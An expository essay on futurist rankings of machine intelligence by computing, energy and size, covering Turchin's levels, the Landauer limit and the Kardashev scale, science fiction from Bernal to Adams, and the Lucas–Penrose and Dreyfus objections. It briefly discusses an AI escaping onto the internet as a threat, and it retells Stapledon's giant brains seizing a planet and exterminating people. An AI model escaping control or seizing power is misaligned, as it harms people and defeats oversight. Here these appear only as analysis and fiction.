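# Ranking machine minds by size: futurist hierarchies of intelligence and their critics

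## What it means to rank minds by size

For almost a century, novelists, engineers and futurists have ranked possible machine minds by size, usually starting with a computer about equal to one human brain and ending with an imagined machine that runs on the entire energy output of a star or galaxy. Size can mean memory, computing steps per second, energy use, mass or volume. A ranking by any such physical quantity is a scale-based ranking. Most people who draw one up assume that the larger machine is also more intelligent, and many consider it a higher kind of being. Critics reply that size is the wrong measure, or that human thought has capacities no such machine would have.

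The futurist Alexei Turchin wrote one of the shortest complete rankings, *Sizes of superintelligence*, a forum post of a few lines. The word "superintelligence" could mean different things, he observes, and he sorts the meanings into seven levels:

1. above a human
2. the size of Google
3. a hundred years of humanity's work done in one year
4. the equivalent of all biological evolution in one year
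5. a "Jupiter brain" (a hypothetical computer as big as a planet) that has run a billion simulations of the past
6. a galactic brain
7. a superintelligence with an IQ of 3^3^3

Turchin supports the order by noting that each level physically requires a minimum amount of code, memory and energy. He thinks threats to humanity's survival begin somewhere between the Google-sized system and the one that does a century's work in a year. He places the design of a nanobot, a machine built at the scale of molecules, higher still. An AI that had just escaped onto the internet would be bigger than a human mind but smaller than Google, so it would lack the computing resources to model a nanobot from first principles. Whether such a system is dangerous therefore depends on its size, which Turchin calls a "hidden assumption in AI safety" in his subtitle.

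The levels do not share a unit, however. "Above human" compares abilities, "Google size" refers to a company, the next two levels measure output per year, the planet and the galaxy are physical bodies, and the top level is an IQ score of 3^3^3, or about 7.6 trillion if read as ordinary powers. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, so a score that large has no meaning. A reader of the post pointed out the same problem with the fourth level, "whole biological evolution", which would sit close to the Jupiter brain if it meant all the computing that evolution in some sense performed. Turchin offered to reduce the level to creating something as complex as a human body, which changes it from an amount of computing to a task.

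### Three claims that travel together

A list like Turchin's combines three claims. The ordering claim is that some quantity, usually computing, puts minds in a definite order. The capability claim is that more of this quantity lets a mind do more. The superiority claim is that a mind with more of it is better or higher overall. People tend to accept or reject all three together, but they can accept some and reject others.

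A person with pencil and paper needs about eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and a pocket calculator does it almost instantly. The calculator ranks thousands of times higher in multiplications per second. The person, however, can also notice that a restaurant bill belongs to another table, plan a journey or learn Portuguese. The ordering claim is therefore true for this pair, but the capability claim is false, because even a calculator a million times faster would only give the same products sooner.

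A defender of the rankings will call this unfair, since a calculator runs one fixed procedure, and the fair test compares a general reasoner with a faster copy of itself. That is a good reply. If every step of a person's thinking ran a million times faster, a century of thought would fit into less than an hour. Problems the person could not have solved by evening would come within reach, though the method of reasoning would be the same. The capability claim is most plausible here, where the reasoner is already general and is limited by time or memory.

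Sometimes a mind lacks something other than intelligence. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the example of weather forecasting. Forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary, and small errors in the starting data grow as the forecast runs forward. The number of data points therefore limits the accuracy of any long-range forecast, whether by a person or a machine. Predictions about human societies could face a similar constraint, and there the advantage of a superhuman intelligence over people "may be limited". The dispute depends on how close human forecasters already are to the limit, which the argument does not establish.

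Suppose the speeded-up reasoner spends its hour working out how to empty other people's bank accounts. It can do everything the slow one can and a great deal more, so the capability claim is true, but few people would call it the better mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any final goal can in principle be combined with nearly any level of intelligence. If "superior" only means "able to do more", the superiority claim just restates the capability claim. Any further meaning requires a standard of value, which cannot be derived from a count of operations.

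Much writing on the subject moves between these claims within a single sentence. The forum essay *The Power of Intelligence* uses "superintelligence" for something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or with an arbitrarily large amount of computing, memory and bandwidth, within the laws of physics. Using "or" this way treats the capability claim as settled. Most writers now use Bostrom's definition, which avoids this. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because chess is one domain. The definition also sets no minimum for memory, energy or mass, though two of the three forms of superintelligence Bostrom describes, greater speed and greater numbers, are matters of quantity. By this standard all seven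 of Turchin's levels, except perhaps the lowest, are superintelligences, which is why he wanted finer divisions.

### The quantities

Memory is measured in bits, each of which records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each further bit doubles the number of cases a memory can distinguish, so 33 bits are enough to give every living person a separate label. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev estimated that the world's publications contained about 10^14 bits, by multiplying a hundred million publications by a million bits each. A single large hard drive now holds that much but understands none of it, just as a calculator works quickly without understanding.

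Operations per second count the elementary computing steps that a system performs each second. The CDC 6600, the leading supercomputer of 1964, performed a few million. El Capitan, the fastest in the world in November 2024, reached about 1.7 × 10^18. The unit is imprecise because an "operation" may be a multiplication of two long numbers, a multiplication of two short ones, or the flip of a single bit. In 2018, the American supercomputer Summit scored 1.4 × 10^17 on the standard benchmark and 1.9 × 10^18, about thirteen times as much, on a genetics problem for which its programmers mixed long and short numbers. Comparing two authors' rankings of brains and computers by operations per second therefore requires first checking what each author counted.

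Energy use is measured in watts, or joules per second. A human body at rest uses about 100 watts, humanity used about 1.7 × 10^13 watts in 2015, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A human brain has a mass of 1.4 kilograms, and Jupiter 1.9 × 10^27 kilograms. Neither energy use nor mass measures thinking directly. They appear in the rankings because computers are made of matter and run on energy, so a futurist who knows how much of each is available can try to estimate how much computing they would support.

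Almost all of these rankings use logarithmic scales, on which each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, usually ten. The numbers vary too widely for an ordinary scale. If one millimetre on a ruler stood for the power output of a resting human body, the mark for the Sun would be some 400,000 light-years away, several times the width of the Milky Way. On a logarithmic scale of watts, the body is at 2 and the Sun at 26.6, so both fit on a page. However, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten moves a mark by only one step, which makes very rough guesses look more accurate than they are. The even spacing also suggests that each step adds the same amount of ability, so that going from 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second adds as much as going from 10^15 to 10^16. That claim would need separate evidence.

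### From energy to computing: the Landauer limit

To convert watts into operations per second, a futurist needs to know how much energy each operation uses. Physics sets a minimum for one kind of operation, erasing a bit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that computers inevitably use logical functions whose inputs cannot always be recovered from their outputs. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could come from 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. Landauer showed that this loss of information produces heat.

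*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) explains the simplest case, resetting a one-bit memory to 0. Before the reset, the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Afterward it always holds 0, so its entropy is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the reset must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this requires at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, and at room temperature it is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

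The three physicists also measured the heat released by erasing a bit. They held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water with a laser that jumped ten thousand times a second between two spots, so that the bead could rest in a left-hand well (0) or a right-hand well (1). To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. They repeated the cycle a few hundred times at each setting and averaged the heat. As the cycles grew longer, the average fell towards the Landauer limit and levelled off there. Faster erasure releases more heat, so a useful computer, which has to be fast, will release more than the limit.

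*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual estimate, already in circulation in 2012, that computers use about a billion times more energy than the Landauer limit requires. Futurists see this gap as room for improvement. At the limit, one watt could power about 3.4 × 10^20 bit erasures a second at room temperature, and a computer in the cold of outer space could perform even more because the limit falls with temperature. Many of the very large figures for operations per second in star-sized machines come from multiplying such rates by the power of a star.

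The Landauer limit is a weaker guide than this use of it suggests, because it sets a minimum energy for erasing information, and a computer need not erase at every step. Thirty years after his original paper, Landauer (1991) wrote in *Information is physical* that a computer has no unavoidable minimum energy use per step. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle give off almost no heat, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that clearing its memory for the next job unavoidably uses energy. The limit therefore does not cap the number of operations that a given supply of energy can power. Today's hardware performs far fewer operations per joule than the limit would imply. A ranking that converts watts into operations at the Landauer limit uses one conversion rate out of a wide range, and no machine has ever operated at that rate.

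### Ranking by energy: the Kardashev scale

The best-known ranking by energy sorts civilisations, not minds. In a 1964 paper, Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a radio signal another civilisation might send, so he classified civilisations by the energy they could command (wording reprinted in Ćirković 2016). A Type I civilisation has technology close to Earth's in 1964 and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, for instance by surrounding the star with collectors (a "Dyson sphere"). Type III commands energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

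Kardashev also estimated how long the steps would take. If energy use grows by 1% a year, it takes about 231 years to grow tenfold. Type II lies fourteen factors of ten above Type I, so reaching it takes 14 × 231 years, roughly the 3,200 that Kardashev gave. Type III lies twenty-five factors of ten above Type I and takes about 5,800 years, less than twice as long as Type II. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that growth of 1% a year can continue for several thousand years.

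Later writers changed the scale. Many now define Type I as the use of all the sunlight that falls on a planet, which for the Earth is some 40,000 times Kardashev's figure. Popular books may therefore describe Type I as humanity's future, although Kardashev had already placed humanity there. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan added decimals and moved Type 1.0 to 10^16 watts. His version corresponds to the formula K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, with P in watts, which puts humanity in 2015 at 0.72. Sagan also added letters for the information a civilisation holds, starting with A at a million bits and increasing tenfold with each letter. The letters and numbers were independent, so a civilisation could rank high in information and low in energy. The cosmologist John Barrow proposed a scale on which a civilisation ranks higher the smaller the things it can manipulate, from building blocks down through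 genes, molecules and atoms to the structure of space and time.

Physics does not determine which of these quantities to rank by. Futurists who apply the Kardashev scale to minds add the assumption that a civilisation uses its energy for computing and does so efficiently. Kardashev's types measure energy consumption, so a civilisation that wastes energy ranks above one that does the same work with less.

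### Where the rankings come from

Landauer and Kardashev published in scientific journals, but few of the rankings that borrow from them appeared there. Most come from novels, futurist mailing lists of the 1990s, popular books and, more recently, statements by AI companies. Hardly any passed peer review, the checking of a paper by independent specialists before publication. A ranking may therefore combine a physical constant known to many decimal places with a guess about the brain that no specialist has examined. Corrections, if any, come from readers who ask questions such as what the fourth level is supposed to mean, as Turchin's did.

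## Giant brains in fiction and speculative essays, 1929–1981

The earliest writers on enlarged minds were a crystallographer writing outside his field and a few novelists. They asked what a mind would gain from being made bigger, but had no estimate of the brain's operations per second and no Landauer limit for converting energy into computing. Nearly all found gains. They also found things that growth failed to supply, though they disagreed about what these were.

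### Joining brains together

J. D. Bernal was a crystallographer in his twenties when he published *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), a short book on how humanity might change its surroundings, its bodies and its desires. He calls the limbs of a civilised worker "mere parasites" because they take nine-tenths of the energy in his food and add little to his mental life. He supposes that sooner or later some eminent physiologist will break his neck and have to choose between his body and his life. A machine could keep the brain supplied with blood, as experimenters had already managed with a dog, and surgeons could attach its nerves to instruments, because nerve impulses are electrical. Bernal then imagines this as a normal stage of life. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years, spent partly on dancing, poetry and love-making, a person would move into a short rigid cylinder, see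 through telescopes and microscopes, and live on for three hundred or perhaps a thousand years.

In Bernal's account, minds grow by linking brains together, while the brain in the cylinder stays the same size. He reasons that a surgeon who can join a nerve to an electrical device can also join it to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. He expects such links to become permanent, until several brains work as one compound mind. Each brain would keep some individuality, because its cells would be more densely connected to each other than to those in other brains.

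In Bernal's compound mind, members pass their memories to the common stock before they die, and new members replace them, so the mind can outlive every brain that started it. Members also share feelings directly, which separate people cannot do. They divide the work: some look after the others, some specialise in receiving sensations, and some matter more than others. Bernal calls this a "hierarchy of minds", but it lies inside a single compound mind and sorts the members by their jobs. He expects such minds to perceive, understand and do far more than an individual, but he credits this to their long lives and remote instruments, which would let them watch geological change as movement or look inside a star. Ten linked brains would have both advantages, and he does not claim that twenty would outrank them.

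Bernal gave his scheme about an even chance of coming true. In the chapter on "The Devil", he argued that the hardest obstacle lay in human desires and inner confusions, which psychology barely understood. Linking more brains would not obviously help, since each would bring its own confusions. A newspaper notice of the book, *The Man of the Future*, described future people giving up the body, most present desires and finally separate individuality. The loss of individuality is harsher than in Bernal's own account, where members keep their identity at least until a remote stage when humanity might dissolve into light. Verso's *Red Scientist*, an essay on his life, finds an irony in the missing body, because the record of Bernal's own life leaves it out too. He and his literary executors held back much of his private material from the archives for fifty years.

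### A brain built for size

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) is a history of the next two billion years, in which humanity passes through a series of species, starting with present-day people, the First Men. Some of the Third Men set out to breed a super-brain. They take a fertilised egg, stunt the growth of the body and of the lower parts of the brain, and stimulate the cerebral hemispheres. Their first near-success has a brain twelve feet across, an electric pump for a heart and a room full of tubes for lungs. It goes mad and dies after four years, partly from the weight of its own brain. Four centuries later its makers give up the shape of a brain and induce an embryo's brain cells to grow outwards into pigeon-holes in a round concrete turret some forty feet wide, with passages running between the shelves.

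The size of the brain in the turret eventually gives him superior intelligence, but he takes eight years to reach the mentality of a newborn and almost fifty to match a bright adolescent. Within another decade he has learned everything the Third Men can teach him and regards much of it as folly. He works out relativity and quantum theory, reconstructs the history of life on Earth, solves the problem of good and evil "to his own satisfaction at least", and becomes ruler of the state. His only instincts are curiosity and constructiveness. He does not share people's emotions, but he manages people as a skilled trainer manages animals.

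He then has some ten thousand more brains built, linked by radio telepathy like Bernal's, and for about three thousand years their research succeeds. When it slows, the Great Brains decide to multiply their number a thousandfold, devote the planet's resources to research, and slaughter every animal they have no use for. The Third Men revolt. The Great Brains win the war with a race of remote-controlled slaves and exterminate the rebels, apart from a few caged specimens. They are still no nearer to the ultimate truth, and they realize that a mind needs "something more than mere bulk of brain".

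They next torture the captives for some thousands of years in search of a better kind of brain tissue. The search fails, but in Stapledon's account it shows them that the captives value one another, love, art and bodily activity with the same clear conviction that the Great Brains feel about knowledge. The Great Brains conclude that their worst limitation is their poor insight into values, which they trace to having too little body and lower brain, the parts their makers had suppressed. They cannot add these to themselves, so they begin designing a successor species.

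Stapledon's story is an early and unusually full statement of the objection that a giant mind would lack human capacities. It concedes more than many such objections do, because the Great Brains are as capable as claimed for thousands of years before the trouble starts. His conclusion assumes that a mind can perceive or miss a value, as it can a colour. A reader who rejects this will say that the Great Brains and their captives want different things, and that the Great Brains have learned a fact about the captives without finding any gap in themselves. The conclusion also assumes that perceiving value depends on the body. The only support for this is the plot, in which the Great Brains' makers removed nearly all their instincts. A forty-foot brain with its lower parts intact might still be able to perceive value.

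The Great Brains' change of heart is also limited. They come to understand other values but still act only on their desire for knowledge. By their own account, they build a better-balanced species because it is their nature to care most for knowing, and such a species will know more. Bostrom later generalised this pattern in his orthogonality thesis.

Stapledon still ranks minds, but now by the range of things they can care about instead of by the size of their brains. The successors, the Fifth Men, rank highest so far, with ideals that he places as far beyond the First Men as human ideals are beyond the apes.

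### Machines that shrink as they advance

In Isaac Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), computers take the place of brains. The story follows a line of computers over ten trillion years, and in each episode someone asks the current machine whether entropy, the running-down of the universe, can be reversed. *The Last Question* was Asimov's favourite of his own stories, according to the online book catalogue Inventaire.

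| Machine | Whom it serves | Visible size |
|---|---|---|
| Multivac | Earth, in 2061 | miles of panels, partly underground |
| Planetary AC | one planet | a hundred square miles of land |
| Microvac | one family on a spaceship | a metal rod as long as the ship |
| Galactic AC | all humanity, spread over one galaxy | a thousand feet across |
| Universal AC | humanity in billions of galaxies | a globe two feet across |
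| Cosmic AC | all human minds, merged into one | none, since no part of it is in space |

Ranking the computers in Asimov's "The Last Question" by volume would put them in the wrong order. The Planetary ACs grow for a thousand years, until engineers replace transistors with "molecular valves" and a machine nearly as complicated as the largest of them fits into a family's spaceship. The father on board is pleased that his Microvac is many times more complicated than Multivac. The Galactic AC is large again, most of the Universal AC is in hyperspace, and by the time of the Cosmic AC, size has no meaning that humans can grasp. Asimov ranks the machines by their complexity and by how much of humanity they serve, and treats their size as a side effect of the parts available.

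His characters also measure energy in suns, eight years before Kardashev did. Humanity uses two "sunpower units" a year out of the thousand that its galaxy gives off. In Kardashev's figures, a galaxy gives off about a hundred billion times as much energy as a star.

The machines bring solar power, travel between the stars and a cure for old age. The cure makes the population double every ten years, and one character complains that the Galactic AC, by abolishing death, "has undone all its other solutions". Better machines do not help much against such growth. Going from one full galaxy to a hundred billion takes only thirty-seven doublings, or about 370 years, not the ten thousand years he expects humanity to take to fill the known universe.

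The computers make no visible progress on the question of entropy. Multivac, answering a drunken bet, reports insufficient data for a meaningful answer, and so does the Cosmic AC after collecting data for a hundred billion years. The obstacle is a shortage of data, as in weather forecasting. AC, the last machine in the line, finds the answer only after the universe has ended and no data remains to collect. It spends a "timeless interval" relating all its data in every possible way, learns how to reverse entropy, and begins creation again.

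In the story, the machine therefore needs enough data first, and after that unlimited computing is enough. Asimov gives no reason to think that computing can answer this question. The second law of thermodynamics, which underlies the Landauer limit, applies to large computers as much as to small ones, and his last machine escapes it only because he wrote the story that way. He is just as brief on the superiority claim, saying that the last people fuse with AC one by one and lose their separate identities in a way that is "somehow not a loss but a gain".

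### Barriers instead of a climb

Each of Asimov's Universal ACs designs a more capable successor, and nothing goes wrong. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem made that step the most dangerous one in *Golem XIV*. Golem is a computer that the United States built for $276 billion to plan wars. It refused because it judged the strategy futile, and now it lectures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Bereś's *Potwór z Massachusetts* (2015), the first version came out in Warsaw in 1973, with one lecture by Golem and instructions for its visitors that Lem later dropped. The full version of 1981 added the lecture in which Golem describes other minds of its kind, and is available in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*.

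Lem takes care to separate energy from intellect. In the instructions, which Lem.pl, the writer's official site, reprints, visitors learn that lights above the moderator's seat show how much power Golem is using. A low reading tells them nothing about the level of its remarks, because the lights measure physical processes and not informational ones. Golem makes a similar point about people when it remarks that Kant's intelligence and a shepherd's run on the same few hundred watts. (The instructions put a human brain at five to eight watts, and physiologists usually say about twenty.)

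Golem's own scale puts the human brain at zero and animals below it. Golem asks its audience to imagine inflating a human brain like a balloon. The brain passes an IQ of 200, 300 and 400 and then enters what Golem calls a "zone of silence", where it has grown too much to work as it used to but is not yet organised to work as the next kind of mind. If it gets through, it comes out greatly strengthened and very different, with another zone above it.

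At a barrier, adding to a mind does not improve it until its parts are reorganised. On a steady climb, where every slightly larger mind works slightly better, evolution can proceed by small changes, an engineer can stop at any point, and a futurist can extrapolate to a mind ten times larger. None of this works at a barrier. A bicycle half converted into an aeroplane neither rides nor flies, and more metal will not help. An animal whose brain is paralysed dies before anybody can reorganise it. Golem thinks that the human brain stopped growing for this reason. It also has a low opinion of human genius, which takes only a small reorganisation within one level, and it remarks that an ordinary man is better off than a genius chimpanzee.

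The crossing is also a gamble, because designing a working mind at the next level requires abilities the designer does not yet have. No mind can know in advance whether it will get through or be trapped. Golem got through by dividing itself into a part that did the rebuilding and a part that underwent it. It kept a rescue routine in reserve, but learned afterwards that the routine could not have worked. Its relative Golem XIII entered the same zone by another route, went higher at first and then disintegrated. The people around it called this a "schizophrenic defect".

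Each zone has several exits, some of which are dead ends. Golem compares these to the insects, which evolved external skeletons and have since produced countless species without getting beyond that body plan. The levels therefore form a branching tree, although Golem talks of rungs and ladders. Two minds that have each crossed two barriers may be quite different, and the scheme gives no way to rank them, so the ordering claim fails for such pairs.

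One transition above Golem is a more powerful machine called Honest Annie, from whom people can no longer hear anything. Golem explains that a mind tends to stay silent toward a much weaker one, because anything important would lose its meaning when simplified. People can follow Golem only because it has paused within their reach. Piekutowski observes in *To Hear the Other* that Golem consciously adjusts its way of speaking to a human audience.

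To humans, Honest Annie and Golem XIII look alike because both are expensive machines that have stopped giving useful answers. Golem XIV, which ranks between them, says that Honest Annie has risen and Golem XIII is dead. Its listeners' only independent evidence is that Honest Annie keeps running with her electricity cut off. A ranking based on what machines say to people would place both below much simpler machines that still answer questions.

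Lem has a character, Golem, argue for the barriers, but Golem does not prove that they exist. It relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem concerns proofs and implies nothing about what happens to a brain as it grows. Golem says that a general theory of crossing the barriers is demonstrably impossible but never gives the demonstration, and it admits that it does not know why the barriers come in layers. Its argument from evolution is stronger, because small changes do trap living things in old designs. Engineers can change many parts at once, though, and Golem's own existence shows that people who did not understand a higher mind could still start its development.

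Energy matters again in the story's higher zones. A mind in the twelfth zone would need an ocean to cool it, and one in the eighteenth would melt the continents, so it would have to leave the Earth and settle in a ring around a star. This resembles later ideas of star-sized computers. But Golem has also said that minds in Honest Annie's zone need no outside energy because they can release nuclear energy by thinking, and it never reconciles the two accounts.

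Stapledon's Great Brains regard their missing instincts as a defect, whereas Lem's Golem has no love, does not want any, and holds that the more intelligence a mind has, the less of a person there is in it. Golem regards a fixed personality as a collection of defects that tie a mind to a narrow range of subjects. Lem agreed with part of this. He explains on Lem.pl that writing the lecture convinced him that a brain can exist without a personality, and that playing a character would constrain Golem's mind. He adds that he does not share Golem's opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant.

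### Parody and borrowing

By the late 1970s, audiences were familiar enough with stories in which every giant computer has a larger one above it that Douglas Adams could joke about them in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which began as a BBC radio series in 1978 and became a novel in 1979. A race of hyper-intelligent beings builds a computer called Deep Thought to find the answer to life, the universe and everything. Deep Thought introduces itself as the second greatest computer in the universe of time and space, dismisses its famous rivals as an abacus and a pocket calculator, and speaks with reverence of the greater machine that will come after it.

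According to Fandom's *Deep Thought*, Adams's computer takes seven and a half million years to arrive at the answer 42 but does not know what the question was. It has the Earth built as a second computer to find the question, and the Earth is destroyed just before it finishes. Asimov's machines understand their question but lack the data to answer it, while Adams's has all the computing power it needs, but nobody can say what they wanted it to find out.

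Later futurists have acknowledged some of these influences. In 1972 the physicist Freeman Dyson gave a lecture in London under Bernal's title, *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, and in 1979 he wrote that he had taken the idea of the Dyson sphere from Stapledon's later novel *Star Maker* (1937). According to Author Wars' *The Flesh*, Bernal's chapter on linked brains is back in print in an anthology about the singularity, the futurists' name for a point at which machine intelligence becomes too advanced for humans to predict. Orion's Arm, an online science-fiction setting, uses "toposophic", Golem's word for the relations between minds on different levels, for the levels of its own ranking.

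## Philosophers' objections that more computing is not thinking, 1961–1994

Stapledon's Great Brains learned from experience that growing larger could not give them what they lacked. From 1961, the philosophers J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to prove something similar about digital computers by argument. If any of them is right, the largest possible computer lacks the same thing as a desktop machine, and no ranking by memory or speed can show it. They disagree about what that missing thing is, and several of them accept that a bigger computer could do more.

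### Gödel's theorem: Lucas and Penrose

A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, which is the theorem Lem's Golem relies on. He built a formula that amounts to "this formula has no proof in this system". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that the proof existed, and so would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, which is what the formula means, so the formula is true.

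Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. A computer has a limited number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions, so a patient person could write down everything it does as a series of proofs. Every consistent computer that can do arithmetic is therefore a formal system, with a Gödel formula that it cannot prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true, so Lucas concludes that no computer can do everything a mind can do.

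Making the computer bigger does not remove this limit. Engineers can add the formula it cannot prove as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine is a new system with its own unprovable formula. Even a machine programmed to keep adding such formulas forever still has one it cannot prove. Lucas compares this to counting, where every number has a greater one but no number is greater than all the others.

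Alan Turing, the mathematician who had founded the theory of computing, wrote in 1950 that a person who catches out one machine has won only a petty triumph, because another machine could give the answer. Lucas grants this. He agrees that machines are superior to people in some respects and that the question they fail on is "niggling, even trivial", and insists only that a mind and a machine are not the same thing. A giant computer that outdid humans at almost everything would therefore not affect his argument. He disputes the lowest level of the usual rankings, the computer that is supposed to equal one human brain.

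The weak step in Lucas's argument is the claim that a person can "see" that the formula is true. Gödel proved that if the system is consistent, it cannot prove the formula. A computer can prove that conditional statement about itself. To assert the formula outright, someone must also know that the system is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. The logician Hartley Rogers argued that Lucas needs people to have a special ability to assert their own consistency and still be consistent.

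Lucas answers that human contradictions are slips, like the occasional malfunction of a good machine. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, while people who notice a contradiction give up one of the conflicting claims. He adds that people can argue informally for their own consistency and must assume it to think at all.

These are reasons to believe that people are mostly consistent, but the argument requires them to know it. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system for arithmetic and believed it sound until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him pointing out a contradiction in it. Gödel's theorems rule out only a formal proof, so a computer could also judge, on informal evidence, that it is probably consistent. Turing had noticed in 1947 that such theorems apply to machines that never make mistakes, and he did not expect an intelligent machine to be infallible.

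Lucas replies that a machine which guesses and corrects itself still follows rules, so a person could construct a Gödel formula for those rules too. But that person would have to know that the procedure never settles on a contradiction. Someone might be confident of this for ten axioms, but hardly for ten billion instructions. The human advantage therefore becomes less plausible as the machine grows, while Lucas needs it to hold for machines of any size.

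In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1962), the philosopher C. H. Whiteley thought Lucas's argument that minds are not machines looked like a "logical conjuring-trick". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out that the argument supports a narrower conclusion about self-knowledge. If a person is a machine, that person cannot both know which machine they are and know that the machine is consistent. This is compatible with people being machines.

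Lucas also considers Turing's argument for scale. In a pile of nuclear fuel, a stray neutron has little effect until the pile reaches a critical size, and then it sets off a chain reaction. Turing suggested that a mind might likewise appear above some level of complexity. Lucas accepts that this may be so, but says the result would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act", since its behaviour would not follow from the workings of its parts. This concession covers only systems that cannot be predicted from their parts even in principle, and adding memory to an ordinary computer gives no reason to expect that. It therefore offers little support to a futurist who wants to know whether a big enough computer would think, whatever Lucas calls it.

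Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains that although Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to computers, he had preferred Gödel's because it gave him something more. In 1994 Penrose used Turing's version, which is about programs that never stop. For example, anyone can see that a program searching for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run for ever.

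Suppose that all the methods mathematicians use to recognise programs that never stop amount to one procedure, A. Given a program's number and an input, A stops only when it has established that the program runs for ever on that input. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong. Another program takes a number n and applies A to program n with input n. If this program is number k, running it on k applies A to that same run. If the run stopped, A would have established that it never stops, which would be false. Since A is sound, the run goes on for ever. The reader can therefore see that the run never stops, although A can never establish it.

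Penrose infers that mathematicians do not find truths by any procedure they could know to be sound. He then proposes, more boldly, that the brain uses a physical process no computer can simulate. He expects a future theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity to describe this process, and in 1994 he located it in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells.

This argument, like Lucas's, depends on the word "know". The brain may use a sound procedure that nobody can recognise as sound, or one that works well but is occasionally wrong. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. The physics has a separate problem. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states in question would break down in less than a trillionth of a second in a warm brain, while nerve signals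 take thousandths of a second.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the argument, if successful, would refute the theory that the mind is a computer and show that no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as humans. Penrose would restrict the second conclusion to computers, because on his theory a small device that used the right physics might have insight that even a planet-sized computer would lack.

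### Dreyfus and the man up the tree

Dreyfus made a different objection, starting with the record of actual programs. Brey (2001) writes that Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which hired Dreyfus to evaluate its work on artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led that work. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem.

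Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared such forecasts with the results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost its last official game, in October 1960, in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A program praised for discovering a new proof in geometry had found one known since about 300 AD. Machine translation had begun with an impressive automatic dictionary and then stalled, despite some sixteen million dollars from American government agencies. Dreyfus saw the same pattern everywhere, with early success followed by unexpected difficulty.

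Some researchers wrote that programs had made a slow start and were still at the low end of a continuum of intelligence, but that nothing was known to prevent them from reaching the human end. Dreyfus compared these researchers to a man who wants to reach the moon and is "inching up those last branches toward the top of the tree". The man is higher than he was, but climbing will not take him to the moon. Ranking programs by how far they have come assumes that the human level lies on the same path, and Dreyfus thought the path ended before that level.

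He attributed the gap to how people deal with relevance. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel the jockey has just had with the owner. People ignore thousands of such facts and still notice the one that matters. A program must either check every fact and never finish, or leave some out in advance and sometimes miss the important one.

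Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, made this into a general argument. He assumed that a digital computer applies explicit rules to separate, definite pieces of data. Which rule applies depends on the situation. For example, a knife means different things at dinner, in an operating theatre and in a fight. The computer needs a rule to recognise which situation it is in, that rule depends on a wider situation, and so on without end. People escape this regress because they are always in a situation, with bodies and needs that make some things matter before they start to reason. A programmer could not copy these needs as a list of goals. A man who falls in love discovers that he needs a particular woman, although he had no such definite need before he met her.

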